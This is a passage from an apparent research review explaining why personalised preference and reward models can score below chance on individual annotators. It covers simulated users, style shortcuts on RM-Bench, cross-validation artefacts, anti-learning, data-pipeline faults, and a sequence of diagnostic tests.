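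GPO, the method that learns to predict from a handful of examples, did best on User 8 and worst on Users 2 and 7. It scored 46% on User 2, compared with 82% for the pooled model, and 49% on User 7, compared with 58%. Conflict with the majority can't explain the result for User 2, since the pooled model predicted this user's choices well even though it had no information about them.

VPL's accuracies match the pooled model's to two decimal places for all eight users. VPL may have learned not to use its hidden taste variable at all, or the table may contain a copying error.

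In PersonalLLM, a simulated user is a weighted mixture of reward models that other developers had trained and published. Zollo and colleagues used ten of these models, and Dong and colleagues used eight of them as their users. One of the ten is named "beaver-7b-v1.0-cost", which suggests that it measures something undesirable and gives worse responses higher scores. A user built from such a model would prefer worse responses. User 8 may be this model, although neither paper says so. That would fit another of Dong and colleagues' results, in which a general reward model that they had not yet trained on PersonalLLM scored 40% on User 8 and at least 60% on every other user.

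Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users faithfully depict people. They found that the users' answers to opinion-survey questions had an overall distribution fairly similar to that of the American public's answers, but a population can have a realistic spread of opinions even if no member resembles a real person. The only human annotators in Dong and colleagues' study were five people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, and all five had majority agreement above 80%.

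### The cost in safety and reasoning

Adapting a preference model to particular users may make it worse at judging other things. To measure this, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a general reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is meant to be clearly better. Before fine-tuning, the model was right on 92% of the safety pairs and 84% of the reasoning pairs.

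| Fine-tuned on | Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Separate model for each user | 88% | 83% |
| PersonalLLM | Pooled | 83% | 75% |
| P-SOUPS | Separate model for each user | 82% | 77% |
| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 70% | 58% |

The losses that Dong and colleagues call a "personalization tax" seem to come more from fine-tuning on these particular comparisons than from personalisation, and contradictory comparisons may make them worse. The pooled models, which are not personalised, lost more than the separate ones on both datasets. On P-SOUPS the pooled model lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning without learning to predict anyone's choices. The paper reports only averages over users, so we don't know whether the model that learned User 8's unusual preferences lost more than the rest.

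### How the size of a group matters

User 8 was outnumbered seven to one. Chakraborty and colleagues varied this ratio. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, taken from the same source as P-SOUPS, and trained a single preference model on mixtures of the two.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
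| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

In the first row, with equal numbers from both groups, one model scored fairly well on both, so their preferences can't have been complete opposites. If the groups judged the same pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them, because the two scores (66.8% and 70.4%) add up to 137.2% and the model can match only one group on each pair where they disagree. A single model could therefore have scored higher on the minority than the models in the other rows did. The low minority scores in those rows result from partial disagreement between the groups, combined with training data in which one group outnumbers the other.

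We should be cautious about the exact figures, which may come from only 250 test comparisons per group. All of them are multiples of 0.4%, as they would be with that sample size. If so, only the 10:1 result is significantly below chance at the usual 5% level.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. A pooled model's training objective is smallest when its predicted probabilities equal the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by the groups' sizes. From this they derive a minimum distance between the pooled model's parameters and the parameters that would suit group u:

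distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D.

Here η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is an upper limit on the size of the feature vectors. The smaller and more distinctive the group, the greater the distance must be. But a large distance between parameters doesn't imply that accuracy is below 50%. For example, doubling every weight in a linear model moves its parameters a long way without changing which response scores higher.

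To remedy this, they automatically sorted the simulated annotators into groups, trained a preference model for each group, and then trained the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group was worst off. The sorting put every annotator in the right group after four rounds, which is encouraging, although the annotators had been designed to fall into two groups.

### Rare styles and PAFO

The clearest below-chance group is in the DSP experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where the pooled model scored 31.5% on users with rare tastes and 78.8% on the rest. The way the researchers created the users largely explains these numbers.

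Each prompt has five responses, one per style. A user always chooses their favourite style, and the rejected response is picked at random from the other four. Academic style is the favourite of 60% of users, business style of 25%, and entertainment, literature and plain style of 5% each. Academic responses therefore beat literary ones 60 times for every 5 times they lose, and in every other pair, wins are also proportional to each style's share of users. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these odds exactly if each style's score is the logarithm of its share.

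A model that learned only how popular each style is would score 25% on a user who prefers literary responses. In half of this user's comparisons, the rejected response is academic or business, and the model wrongly ranks it higher. In the other half, the rejected response is in another rare style with the same score, so the model is right half the time. The actual model scored 31.5%, which is not far from 25%. If all five styles had been equally popular, users would have disagreed even more often, but the popularity-only model would have scored 50% on every user.

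Zhao and colleagues' own method, PAFO, tries to raise the accuracy on rare groups without lowering it on common ones. It works in three steps:

1. Train a personalised model on all users' comparisons. It receives a learned code for each user and some of the user's past choices. Because common tastes dominate the data, this model serves as the specialist for the majority.
2. Make a copy for each minority group and continue training it on that group's comparisons alone. These copies are the minority specialists.
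3. Start a final model from one of the minority specialists and train it on everyone. For each comparison, it has to predict the user's recorded choice and also match the probability that the specialist for the user's group assigns to that choice.

The last step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. A specialist's probability contains more information than the recorded choice, since it also reflects how strongly the group would prefer one response. The final model needs the user's code and past choices to make predictions, but not the user's group.

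On DSP, PAFO scored 74.5% on the minority and 78.7% on the majority. Its 43-point improvement for the minority is relative to the pooled model, and most of it comes from P-RLHF, the personalised method on which PAFO builds, which already scored 69.7% on the minority and 78.4% on the majority. Giving the minority's comparisons more weight in training raised the minority score to 72.7% but lowered the majority score to 76.4%. PAFO itself therefore adds about five points for the minority, without lowering the majority's score.

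The specialist models show why the third step is necessary. After further training on only the minority's comparisons, the model's accuracy on the minority rose to 82.7%, but its accuracy on the majority fell from 78.4% to 49.4%. A model can therefore predict even common preferences poorly when it learns from people who don't share them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested PAFO on PersonalLLM with 100 simulated users, each with 20 training and 20 test comparisons. They drew each user's mixture of the ten reward models from a distribution that puts nearly all the weight on one of them, so most users are practically copies of a single reward model. Each comparison paired the user's best response to a prompt with their worst. The minority was the 15 users with the lowest support rate, which is the average share of other users who would have made the same choices.

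This definition doesn't require anyone to oppose the majority on most comparisons, and the pooled model scored 56.7% on the minority (170 of 300 predictions correct). GPO scored only 34.0% (102 of 300), although it had information about each user. Zhao and colleagues' explanation, that common tastes dominate training, may apply here too, but GPO was only one point more accurate than the pooled model on the majority, so it had not become much better at predicting common tastes.

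The same method had scored 81% on User 8 in Dong and colleagues' experiment. The amount of data may well explain the difference, since Dong and colleagues trained on up to 100,000 comparisons and Zhao and colleagues had 2,000 in total, but the experiments also differ in many other ways, including the base model and the choice of users. Whatever the reason, a method's success with one simulated dissenter is weak evidence that it will work for others.

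PAFO scored 75.0% on the PersonalLLM minority and 91.1% on the majority, while P-RLHF scored 70.3% and 89.3%. The gain for the minority is 14 comparisons out of 300. All 300 come from 15 users who may represent only one or two distinct tastes, so the gain could easily be luck.

Applying PAFO to real annotators would also require a way to find the minority groups before training. Zhao and colleagues could calculate support rates because every simulated user can score every response. For real people, a researcher would have to estimate those rates from the comparisons that annotators happen to share.

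## How can a score fall below chance without any conflict of preferences?

Preferences conflict when an annotator and the people who supplied the training data would choose differently between the same two responses. But a model can score well below 50% on an annotator even if the annotator and those people would all make the same choice every time.

### Shortcuts that reverse

Suppose that in most training comparisons the better response was also longer and had more headings and bullet points. A model can then predict most of the choices by rewarding length and formatting, even if the annotators chose those responses for their accuracy. This shortcut gives the wrong answer whenever the better response is shorter and has less formatting.

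Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, to measure how much damage this does. For most prompts, they had GPT-4o write a correct response and one with an error. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt, each between a correct and an incorrect response. A comparison is "normal" if both responses have the same style, "easy" if the correct response has the more elaborate style, and "hard" if the incorrect response does.

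In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 points to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which is wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66, an increase about twenty times as large as the original gap between the two sentences.

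Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models. These are four of the top 20:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0 | 88.4% | 66.5% | 33.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The paper's headline figure of 46.6% is the accuracy of one model, Skywork, on the hard comparisons, although the abstract makes it sound like an average over several leading models. Skywork had the best overall average. On the hard comparisons, 13 of the top 20 models scored below chance (50%). SOLAR seems to have the opposite bias, since it did better when the correct response was the plainer one.

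We can roughly estimate how much style affects the Skywork model's scores. Suppose the score gap between a correct and an incorrect response in the same style follows a bell curve, and a more elaborate style adds a fixed bonus to a response's score. The normal accuracy then implies that correctness raises the score by an average of 0.67 standard deviations of that gap. The easy accuracy implies a style bonus of 0.56 standard deviations, and the hard accuracy implies one of 0.75. So style affects the score about as much as correctness does, and the two roughly cancel out in the hard comparisons.

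The Skywork model did much worse on the hard comparisons in mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%). Its average over all the mathematics comparisons was 60.6%, so it must have been right on about 77% of the easy and normal ones. An annotator who asked only mathematics questions and always chose the correct answer would be making the same choices as almost everyone else, but the model would score below 50% on those choices if more than about 55% of the comparisons were hard.

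All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table shows the effect a shortcut can have but doesn't measure how well current reward models resist it. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the same split into easy, normal and hard comparisons.

How much a length shortcut helps or hurts also depends on the dataset. In Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that picking the response with more words matched the annotator's choice in only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out comparisons. A model that had learned elsewhere to reward length would gain almost nothing from doing so on this dataset.

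### Colored MNIST

It is easier to see the reversal in an artificial task where the researchers set every correlation themselves. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) created one in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

1. They labelled the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other, and then flipped a random quarter of the labels. A model that reads every digit perfectly is therefore right 75% of the time.
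2. They coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in another.
3. In the test set, they made the colour match the label for only 10% of the images.

A neural network trained in the ordinary way on both training sets was 87.4% accurate on them and 17.1% accurate on the test set. It relied mainly on colour, which was more reliable than the digit during training. The same kind of network trained on grey images was 73.0% accurate on the test set. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two yes-or-no inputs, one for the digit and one for the colour. In that version, the ordinary method gives the wrong answer 90% of the time after the reversal.

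The relation between digit and label is the same in training and testing. If the digit stands for a response's quality and the colour for its length, the test set corresponds to an annotator with ordinary tastes who happened to see mostly pairs in which the better response was shorter. A researcher who saw only the 17% accuracy might conclude that this person's tastes were the opposite of everyone else's. Reversing the network's predictions would make them right 83% of the time, but only on images where the colour is misleading, because the network would still rely on colour instead of the digit.

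Arjovsky and colleagues' method looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training set. Colour doesn't qualify, because its reliability differs between the two training sets. The method raised test accuracy to 66.9%, but it requires a record of which training set each image came from. They point out that the creators of MNIST shuffled together digits from different writers, which discarded information about what stays stable across writers. Pooling many annotators' comparisons loses the same kind of information. If the dataset records who made each comparison, a researcher can check whether length predicts choices equally well for everyone, but a pooled model can't detect such differences.

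### Cross-validation on a few comparisons

When an annotator has few comparisons, researchers may not want to set any aside only for testing. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this by training the model on all but one comparison, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each comparison.

Suppose an annotator chose the longer response in 10 of 20 pairs, and we test a model whose only feature is length by leaving out one pair at a time and training on the other 19. The model predicts whichever choice was more common in those 19. If the annotator chose the longer response in the left-out pair, the training pairs contain 9 longer choices and 10 shorter ones, so the model wrongly predicts "shorter". If the annotator chose the shorter response, the model wrongly predicts "longer", so its leave-one-out accuracy is 0%.

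If the annotator had chosen the longer response 11 times, the model would always predict "longer" and score 55%. A single choice can therefore change leave-one-out accuracy from 0% to 55%.

The scores are still right on average. If many annotators are indifferent to length and each judges 20 pairs, about 18% of them will choose the longer response exactly 10 times and score 0%. The others will average 61%. The average over everyone is exactly 50%, which is also the accuracy the model would have on new choices by these annotators.

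The binomial test isn't valid here because the 20 results aren't independent. Each comparison also helps to train the models that predict the other 19. If the results were independent and the true rate were 50%, a score of 0 out of 20 would have a probability of about one in a million, but here it occurs for more than one annotator in six.

A reader commenting on Etzel's *below-chance classification accuracy* (2013), a post on a blog about classifying brain recordings, got 0% accuracy from leave-one-out testing on a dataset with 45 examples of each of two classes. The reader eventually traced this to the same imbalance. The usual remedy is to train the model on equal numbers of each class. In our example, this means also removing one comparison of the other kind, so that the model trains on 9 of each and has to guess.

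Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) studied the general problem in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*. It arises because the training and test examples come from the same fixed total. Let D be the difference between the means of two classes on some feature, with n examples of each class. If n₁ examples of each class are for training and n₂ are for testing, then

nD = n₁D₁ + n₂D₂,

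where D₁ is the difference in the training examples and D₂ the difference in the test examples. If D is zero, D₂ equals −(n₁/n₂)D₁, so the two differences always have opposite signs. Whatever the classifier learns from the training examples is then wrong for the test examples. If D is large, small shifts in D₁ and D₂ don't change their signs, and the problem disappears.

Etzel (2016) illustrates this in a blog post that shares the paper's title. The post uses 12 random numbers from each of two classes whose true means are 0.1 and −0.1. With four numbers from each class held out for testing, the class with the higher mean in the training set had the lower mean in the test set, and the classifier got only one of the eight test examples right.

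According to Jamalabadi and colleagues, cross-validation scores have a lopsided distribution when samples are small and effects are weak, with the most common scores above chance and a minority far below it. The indifferent annotators in our example follow the same pattern: most score around 61% and the rest score zero. Jamalabadi and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of effect size and recommend reporting p-values from randomisation tests, which compare the real score with scores obtained after shuffling the labels. For the annotator with 10 longer choices out of 20, every shuffle would also contain 10 longer choices and score 0%, so the test would correctly show that the real score is not unusual.

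This problem barely affects a pooled model, because leaving out a few of one annotator's comparisons hardly changes what the model learns from everyone else's. It mainly affects models fitted to one person's 15 or 20 comparisons, particularly if the person's tastes are weak. A single split into training and test halves doesn't fully remove the risk. If a person chose the longer response in 10 of 20 comparisons, and 6 of those choices fall in the training half, only 4 fall in the test half. The one-feature model will learn to predict the longer response and score 40% on the test.

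### Datasets that are "anti-learnable"

Some researchers think that below-chance scores can also come from the structure of the data. *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron* (Kowalczyk and Chapelle, 2005) describes datasets on which most algorithms do well in training but systematically worse than chance in testing. The paper distinguishes this "anti-learning" from overfitting.

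The main real example comes from medicine. In *Large Validation of Anti-learnable Signature in Classification of Response to Chemoradiotherapy* (2007), Kowalczyk, Greenawalt and colleagues tried to predict from gene activity which of 25 patients with one type of oesophageal cancer would respond well to treatment. Several algorithms classified the training patients almost perfectly but the held-out patients worse than chance. Reversing the predictions gave good results. The ordinary approach had worked well for the project's other 21 patients, who had a different type of oesophageal cancer.

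*Classification of Anti-learnable Biological and Synthetic Data* (Kowalczyk, 2007) gives a possible explanation. Suppose many species compete for limited resources. In one class of cases, a single species gains a lot and all the others lose a little. In the other, a single species loses a lot and the others gain a little. Two cases from the same class usually involve different species, and they then resemble each other less than two cases from opposite classes do. A classifier that relies on similarity between examples therefore tends to pick the wrong class.

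Suppose an annotator gives equal weight to accuracy, warmth, brevity and humour. In every comparison, the chosen response is 4 points better than the rejected one on one quality and 1 point worse on each of the other three, so its total is 1 point higher. A simple linear model adds up the differences between the chosen and rejected responses in training and uses the sum as its reward direction.

If accuracy decided all the training comparisons, the reward direction is proportional to (4, −1, −1, −1). Now suppose that warmth decides a new comparison, so that the difference is (−1, 4, −1, −1). The chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score is

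4(−1) + (−1)(4) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = −6,

and the model picks the wrong response. If the model trains equally on comparisons decided by accuracy and by warmth, it is still wrong when brevity decides. But once it has seen all four kinds equally often, its reward direction is proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1), which is the annotator's actual taste, and it is right every time.

Kowalczyk proves a similar result for a family of common classifiers, which misclassify every case where the large change is in a species that did not have the large change in any training case. In his simulations with 200 species, accuracy was far below chance for small training sets, and the effect disappeared for large ones. With only four qualities, the effect would probably disappear from a personalised model after a handful of comparisons. For it to affect an annotator with 15 comparisons, there would have to be many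 different qualities, each deciding only a few choices.

Etzel would want very strong evidence before accepting that below-chance scores in brain imaging reflect anti-learning. In the 2013 post, Etzel recommends first looking for mislabelled examples and faulty preprocessing, and in the 2016 post accepts Jamalabadi and colleagues' explanation as likely in many cases. In Etzel's experience, below-chance results tend to occur when there is too little data to detect a weak effect.

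Cross-validation alone probably doesn't explain Kowalczyk and colleagues' result. They shuffled the patients' labels 1,000 times and repeated the whole analysis, including the cross-validation. When they used many genes, the real accuracy was lower than 99% of the shuffled results. But a low p-value doesn't show whether the cause is an unusual biological mechanism or a fault in the data. When another reader of Etzel's blog reported 30% accuracy on real data and 50% on shuffled data, Etzel replied that something was wrong, probably a labelling or processing error. That seems a reasonable worry about the cancer data too, given that there were only 25 patients and no mechanism has been confirmed.

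Etzel warns against flipping a person's score after seeing that it is below chance, because this would make even noise look predictable. For example, if a model guesses at random on annotators with 15 comparisons each and we flip every score below 50%, the average rises to about 60%. Kowalczyk's method avoids this problem because it uses only the training data to decide whether to reverse the classifier, and then tests the result on fresh cases.

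### Faults in the data pipeline

A researcher should check that the data file contains the choices the annotator actually made before looking for an explanation in the annotator's tastes or in the model. Random swaps of the chosen and rejected responses have the same effect as an annotator's random slips, so they normally have to affect more than half of the comparisons to push a score below 50%. The most likely data faults are therefore those that affect all of one annotator's comparisons, such as a wrong setting or a badly converted file.

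A misunderstood rating scale is another such fault. If an annotator thinks 1 means "best" when it means "worst", every comparison derived from their ratings will be backwards. PRISM has some protection against this, because the highest-rated chatbot continued the conversation. A participant who had the scale backwards would have kept talking to their least favourite chatbot and might have noticed.

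Mixing up left and right can affect the score differently depending on how it happens. If a website records only which side the annotator clicked, and a script later assumes the opposite layout for every pair, all the choices are reversed. If the website instead shuffled the sides and lost the order, the choices become random and the score moves to 50%.

Careless clicking can also lead to a below-chance score if the website doesn't randomise which side each response appears on. Suppose the stronger chatbot's response is on the right in 70% of pairs, and the preference model always scores it higher. For an annotator who always clicks left without reading, the model's accuracy will be 30%.

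Formatting errors are harder to spot because the choices themselves are recorded correctly. Eldagla and colleagues found one in the public code for LoRe, which stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list. As a result, the rejected response reached the model with square brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. The model could then identify the rejected response from this punctuation, without learning anything about what people like.

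Testing on the held-out comparisons didn't reveal the fault because they had it too. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model that LoRe builds on. They also removed the 151 conversation turns, out of 12,999, in which the rejected response was missing and the code had supplied an empty pair of brackets. LoRe's developers had reported higher accuracies, and the formatting fault accounts for the difference, according to private correspondence between the two groups.

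This fault raised the scores, but the reverse fault would lower them. If one annotator's held-out comparisons had the brackets around the chosen response instead, a model that had learned to avoid brackets would score about 2% on that annotator, whatever their preferences.

The formatting fault would also hide swapped labels if the swap happened before this code ran. The code would put the brackets around whichever response the file listed as rejected, so the model would still score about 98%. A high score therefore doesn't show that an annotator's labels are correct.

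In the cancer data, too, one paper seems to have reversed the class labels. Kowalczyk and colleagues list 14 good responders and 11 bad ones, while Kowalczyk's own paper on the same patients gives 11 who responded and 14 who did not. Swapping the class names throughout wouldn't change the accuracy, so this can't explain the below-chance results, but it does show how easily such labels get reversed, even in papers about below-chance prediction.

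### When annotators write their own prompts

Because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, it is hard to tell whether a low score is due to the participant or to the prompts.

Suppose a model is right on 35% of comparisons about programming and 70% of all others, no matter who the annotator is. A shortcut could explain the low accuracy on programming, as in the hard code comparisons in RM-Bench. If programming makes up 20% of an annotator's comparisons, the model scores 63% on them. If it makes up 80%, the model scores 42%. These two annotators may have exactly the same tastes, since the difference in scores comes entirely from their prompts.

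More data from the same person won't necessarily reveal the problem. If the second annotator keeps asking about programming, the score will stay near 42%, and with enough comparisons it will be significantly below chance. Unlike a low score due to bad luck, this one won't rise on a retest, so a researcher could easily mistake it for systematic disagreement.

The responses can cause the same difficulty. If Eldagla and colleagues had generated separate responses for each of their synthetic users, a model could have predicted the choices by detecting which user a response was written for. It would have appeared to capture 60 different tastes while applying a single rule to everyone. To avoid this, they generated a pool of 20 responses for each of 60 prompts and had all the users judge responses from these shared pools. On 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two users made opposite choices. Differences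 between the prompts or responses can't explain these disagreements, because the users were judging the same pair.

We can't make this comparison in real datasets with personal prompts, because each annotator judges different pairs. A score of 42% could come from an annotator with typical tastes who asked about topics on which the model is wrong for everyone, or from one with unusual tastes who asked about ordinary topics. To tell which, we would need to know how the model does on other people who judged the same pairs, or at least asked about the same topics.

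## Which tests separate conflicting preferences from a failure of generalisation?

Once luck is no longer a plausible explanation for a score below 50%, a researcher needs to check the model against other people's judgements of the same comparisons. If the model predicts those judgements well, the annotator's preferences conflict with the other people's. If it gets them wrong too, it has failed to generalise, and the annotator's preferences may be ordinary.

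Six tests can help, and the order matters because the early ones remove explanations that would make the later results hard to interpret.

| Test | If preferences conflict | If the model fails to generalise | Uninformative when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the model on fresh comparisons | Score stays low | Score stays low if the new prompts resemble the old ones | The question is conflict or failure; this test mainly rules out luck |
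| 2. Compare the annotator with other people on the same pairs | Annotator opposes most people, and the model predicts them well | Annotator agrees with most people, and the model is wrong about them too | Nobody else judged the pairs, or people split evenly |
| 3. Show the same pairs again | Choices mostly repeat | Choices mostly repeat | The question is conflict or failure; this test only rules out inconsistency |
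| 4. Fit one model to this annotator and one to a random other annotator | The annotator's own model predicts better | Both predict about equally well | There are few comparisons, or the two people judged different topics |
| 5. Break the score down by topic, length and style | Score is low even when length and style are equal | Score is low only where the shortcut misleads | The conflict is itself about length or style |
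| 6. Plant a known preference in the data | The method finds it | The method finds it | Always, on its own; it tells us whether to trust test 4 |

If one annotator's choices are all reversed in the data file, every row of the results will look like conflict. A researcher should first show the annotator a few of their recorded choices and ask whether they are correct.

### Fresh comparisons

Conflicting preferences and shortcuts both keep a score low on fresh comparisons. Because annotators tend to return to the same topics, this test is more useful if half of the new prompts come from a shared list that other people are also judging. If the score is low only on the annotator's own prompts, the prompts are a more likely cause than the annotator's tastes.

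The shared prompts also allow comparison of the annotator with other people. If the researcher repeats some of the pairs later, one round of data collection is enough for the first three tests.

### Other people's choices on the same pairs

The most direct test is to measure how often the annotator and the model each agree with the majority of the other annotators, which shows whether the model is wrong about everyone.

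When an annotator is compared with the majority, that majority has to exclude the annotator's own choice. If three people choose at random between two responses, each will agree with the majority of the three 75% of the time, because a person is in the minority only when the other two both pick the other response. For this reason, *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of 32 trained annotators judging chatbot replies departed from the majority of the others.

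How much disagreement is normal depends on how hard the pairs are. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes a dataset of summaries on which researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time for the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the time for the easiest, where a person had written one of the summaries. An annotator who agrees with others on 60% of hard pairs is therefore not very unusual.

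Agreement rose to about 95% when those researchers discussed their choices with each other. This suggests that many of the original disagreements weren't firm conflicts of taste, although some may have given way to their colleagues.

### The same pairs again

Retest consistency tells us whether the annotator has a stable preference for the model to be wrong about. If the annotator slips at random with probability e each time, they make the same choice twice when they slip on neither occasion or on both:

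consistency = (1 − e)² + e², so e = ½(1 − √(2 × consistency − 1)).

The slip rate limits how extreme a true score can be. A model that always predicted the annotator's error-free choice would score 1 − e, and one that always predicted the opposite would score e. If consistency is 52%, the slip rate is 40%, so a true score of 35% is impossible under these assumptions. If a researcher found both, the slips couldn't be random.

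An annotator might, for example, always click on the left. Such an annotator would be 100% consistent if the repeated pairs kept their original layout and 0% consistent if the sides were swapped. It therefore makes sense to swap the sides on half of the repeats and compare consistency between the two halves.

People often don't repeat their own earlier preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time, or 59% when their original preference was slight. If every change had been a switch to the other response, 68% would imply a slip rate of 20%. Participants could also answer "about the same", so reversals were probably less frequent than this assumes.

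The retest has to use the original format, because changing the format can change the preference an annotator expresses. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 annotators to rate responses one at a time and, on another occasion, to choose between the same responses in pairs. An annotator's ratings implied the same preference as their direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different annotators agreed when both chose directly (59%). Most mismatches between an annotator's ratings and choices involved a tie in one of the formats, and reversals made up 12% of cases.

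Researchers should also pick the repeated pairs at random rather than choose those on which the annotator most surprisingly opposed everyone else, since those are the most likely to contain slips. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their ratings changed most on the texts where annotators had originally disagreed most. The correlation between the two annotators rose to 0.68, while no pair of annotators had correlated above 0.24 in the first round.

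Comparing two annotators' consistency requires giving both the same repeated items. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which actions people want from robots, used the same 20 repeated scenarios for every participant. Twenty repeats would be rather few for pairwise comparisons, because the standard error is about 9 percentage points when true consistency is 82%.

High consistency doesn't prove that an annotator has unusual tastes, because people can interpret the instructions differently and still be consistent, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and everyone else takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", that annotator's choices will conflict with the others' on every retest, even if they would all like the same chatbot. Asking annotators to explain a few of their choices could reveal the different interpretations.

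### One model per annotator

A researcher can test for conflicting preferences by fitting a model to part of the annotator's comparisons and measuring its accuracy on the rest. Models fitted to randomly chosen other annotators then predict the same held-out choices. If the annotator's tastes differ from other people's, the annotator's own model should predict those choices more accurately than the other models do.

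Checking whether the annotator's own model beats the pooled model, normally a reasonable test, is too easy when the pooled model scores below chance on that annotator. If the pooled model scores 38%, a coin flip would be expected to beat it with 50%.

The main difficulty is that another annotator may differ in topics as well as tastes. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a different task, in which a language model used a person's earlier news articles to help predict the category of a new one. Replacing that history with a random other person's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but the same swap lowered it by 8.7 points when the model received only the category labels of the earlier articles, without their text. The person's own history beat artificial histories matched to it in category and content by only 0.9 points, so the 10.1-point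 drop is not strong evidence of personalisation.

Preference models could fail in the same way. A model fitted to someone who asks about cooking may do badly on someone who asks about programming, even if both like the same kind of answer. The best solution is to fit all the models to pairs that all the annotators judged. If there are no such pairs, the comparison annotators should at least have judged similar topics.

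Annotators whose identities are swapped should have similar amounts of data. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), an audit of recommender systems that learn separate weights for each user, swaps weights only between users with similar levels of activity. The swap has to come after training, because a model trained on swapped identities would learn to use them.

Whether the model has trained on the annotator matters too. In an experiment by Romanova and colleagues with separate groups of users, a person's own history beat a similar person's by 3.2 points for people the model had trained on. For new people, the advantage was 0.65 points, with an interval that included zero.

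He et al. ran a cleaner version of the test, in which several annotators judged each item. They gave language models examples of one annotator's judgments and asked them to predict that annotator's other judgments. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness with the annotator's own examples than with other people's. This is evidence that annotators really differ, but they may differ in habit rather than taste, because always guessing the annotator's most common answer ("A", "B" or "Neutral") was not significantly worse than the personalised predictions.

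For a single annotator, the gap between the two kinds of model is as noisy as the scores. Romanova and colleagues had about five test articles per person, and a tenth of the people seemed to account for half of the total effect. But when they simulated people who all benefited equally, the effect was concentrated to almost the same degree.

### Topic, length and style

To check whether the choice of topics explains an annotator's low score, a researcher can take the model's accuracy on other people's comparisons about each topic and average it, weighted by how often the topic appears in the annotator's comparisons. This estimates the score that an annotator with ordinary tastes would get on the same mixture of topics. If the expected score is 55% and the actual score is 38%, topics explain only part of the low score.

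Pairs of responses with about the same length are the most useful for testing the effect of length. Neither a length shortcut in the model nor an annotator's preference for brevity can affect the score much on these pairs. If the score returns to normal on them, length is probably the source of the below-chance result, but this test can't show which of the two explanations is correct.

Splitting the comparisons by whether the annotator chose the longer response is a mistake, because a model that always prefers the longer response will score 100% on one group and 0% on the other, whatever the annotator's tastes.

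The effect of response length also needs checking separately for each annotator. Eldagla and colleagues found that length barely predicts choices in Community Alignment as a whole, but the result would be about the same if half of the annotators chose the longer response 70% of the time and the other half chose it 30% of the time.

If annotators can answer "Neutral", the researcher should also break the score down by answer, because a model that rarely answers "Neutral" can score below chance on an annotator who often does, even if their preferences don't conflict. In He and colleagues' study, four language models given no examples of anyone's judgments scored 5% to 18% on one annotator's harmlessness judgments, where random guessing would score 33%. The most likely explanation is that this annotator chose "Neutral" very often, since the models chose it at most about 2% of the time and the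 annotators overall chose it 44% of the time. When the models were given four examples of this annotator's own judgments, their average accuracy rose to 78%.

### Planting a preference

If an annotator's own model does no better than other people's models, it could be because the annotator has ordinary tastes or because the method can't detect unusual ones from so little data. We can find out by giving it a preference to detect:

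1. Keep the annotator's response pairs but discard their choices.
2. Generate new choices from a known rule, such as preferring the shorter response, with slips at the annotator's own rate.
3. Fit and compare the models exactly as before.
4. Repeat this many times, then try weaker preferences until the method no longer finds them.

Eldagla and colleagues ran a version of this test on PRISM by planting opposite preferences in two groups of users. To check that the method didn't detect preferences where none existed, they also swapped the chosen and rejected responses at random and refitted the model. Its accuracy was 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment, close to the 50% expected by chance.

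A planted preference is usually simpler than a real one. A method that detects a consistent preference for short responses might still miss a preference for short answers to factual questions and detailed answers to emotional ones.

### One annotator, two explanations

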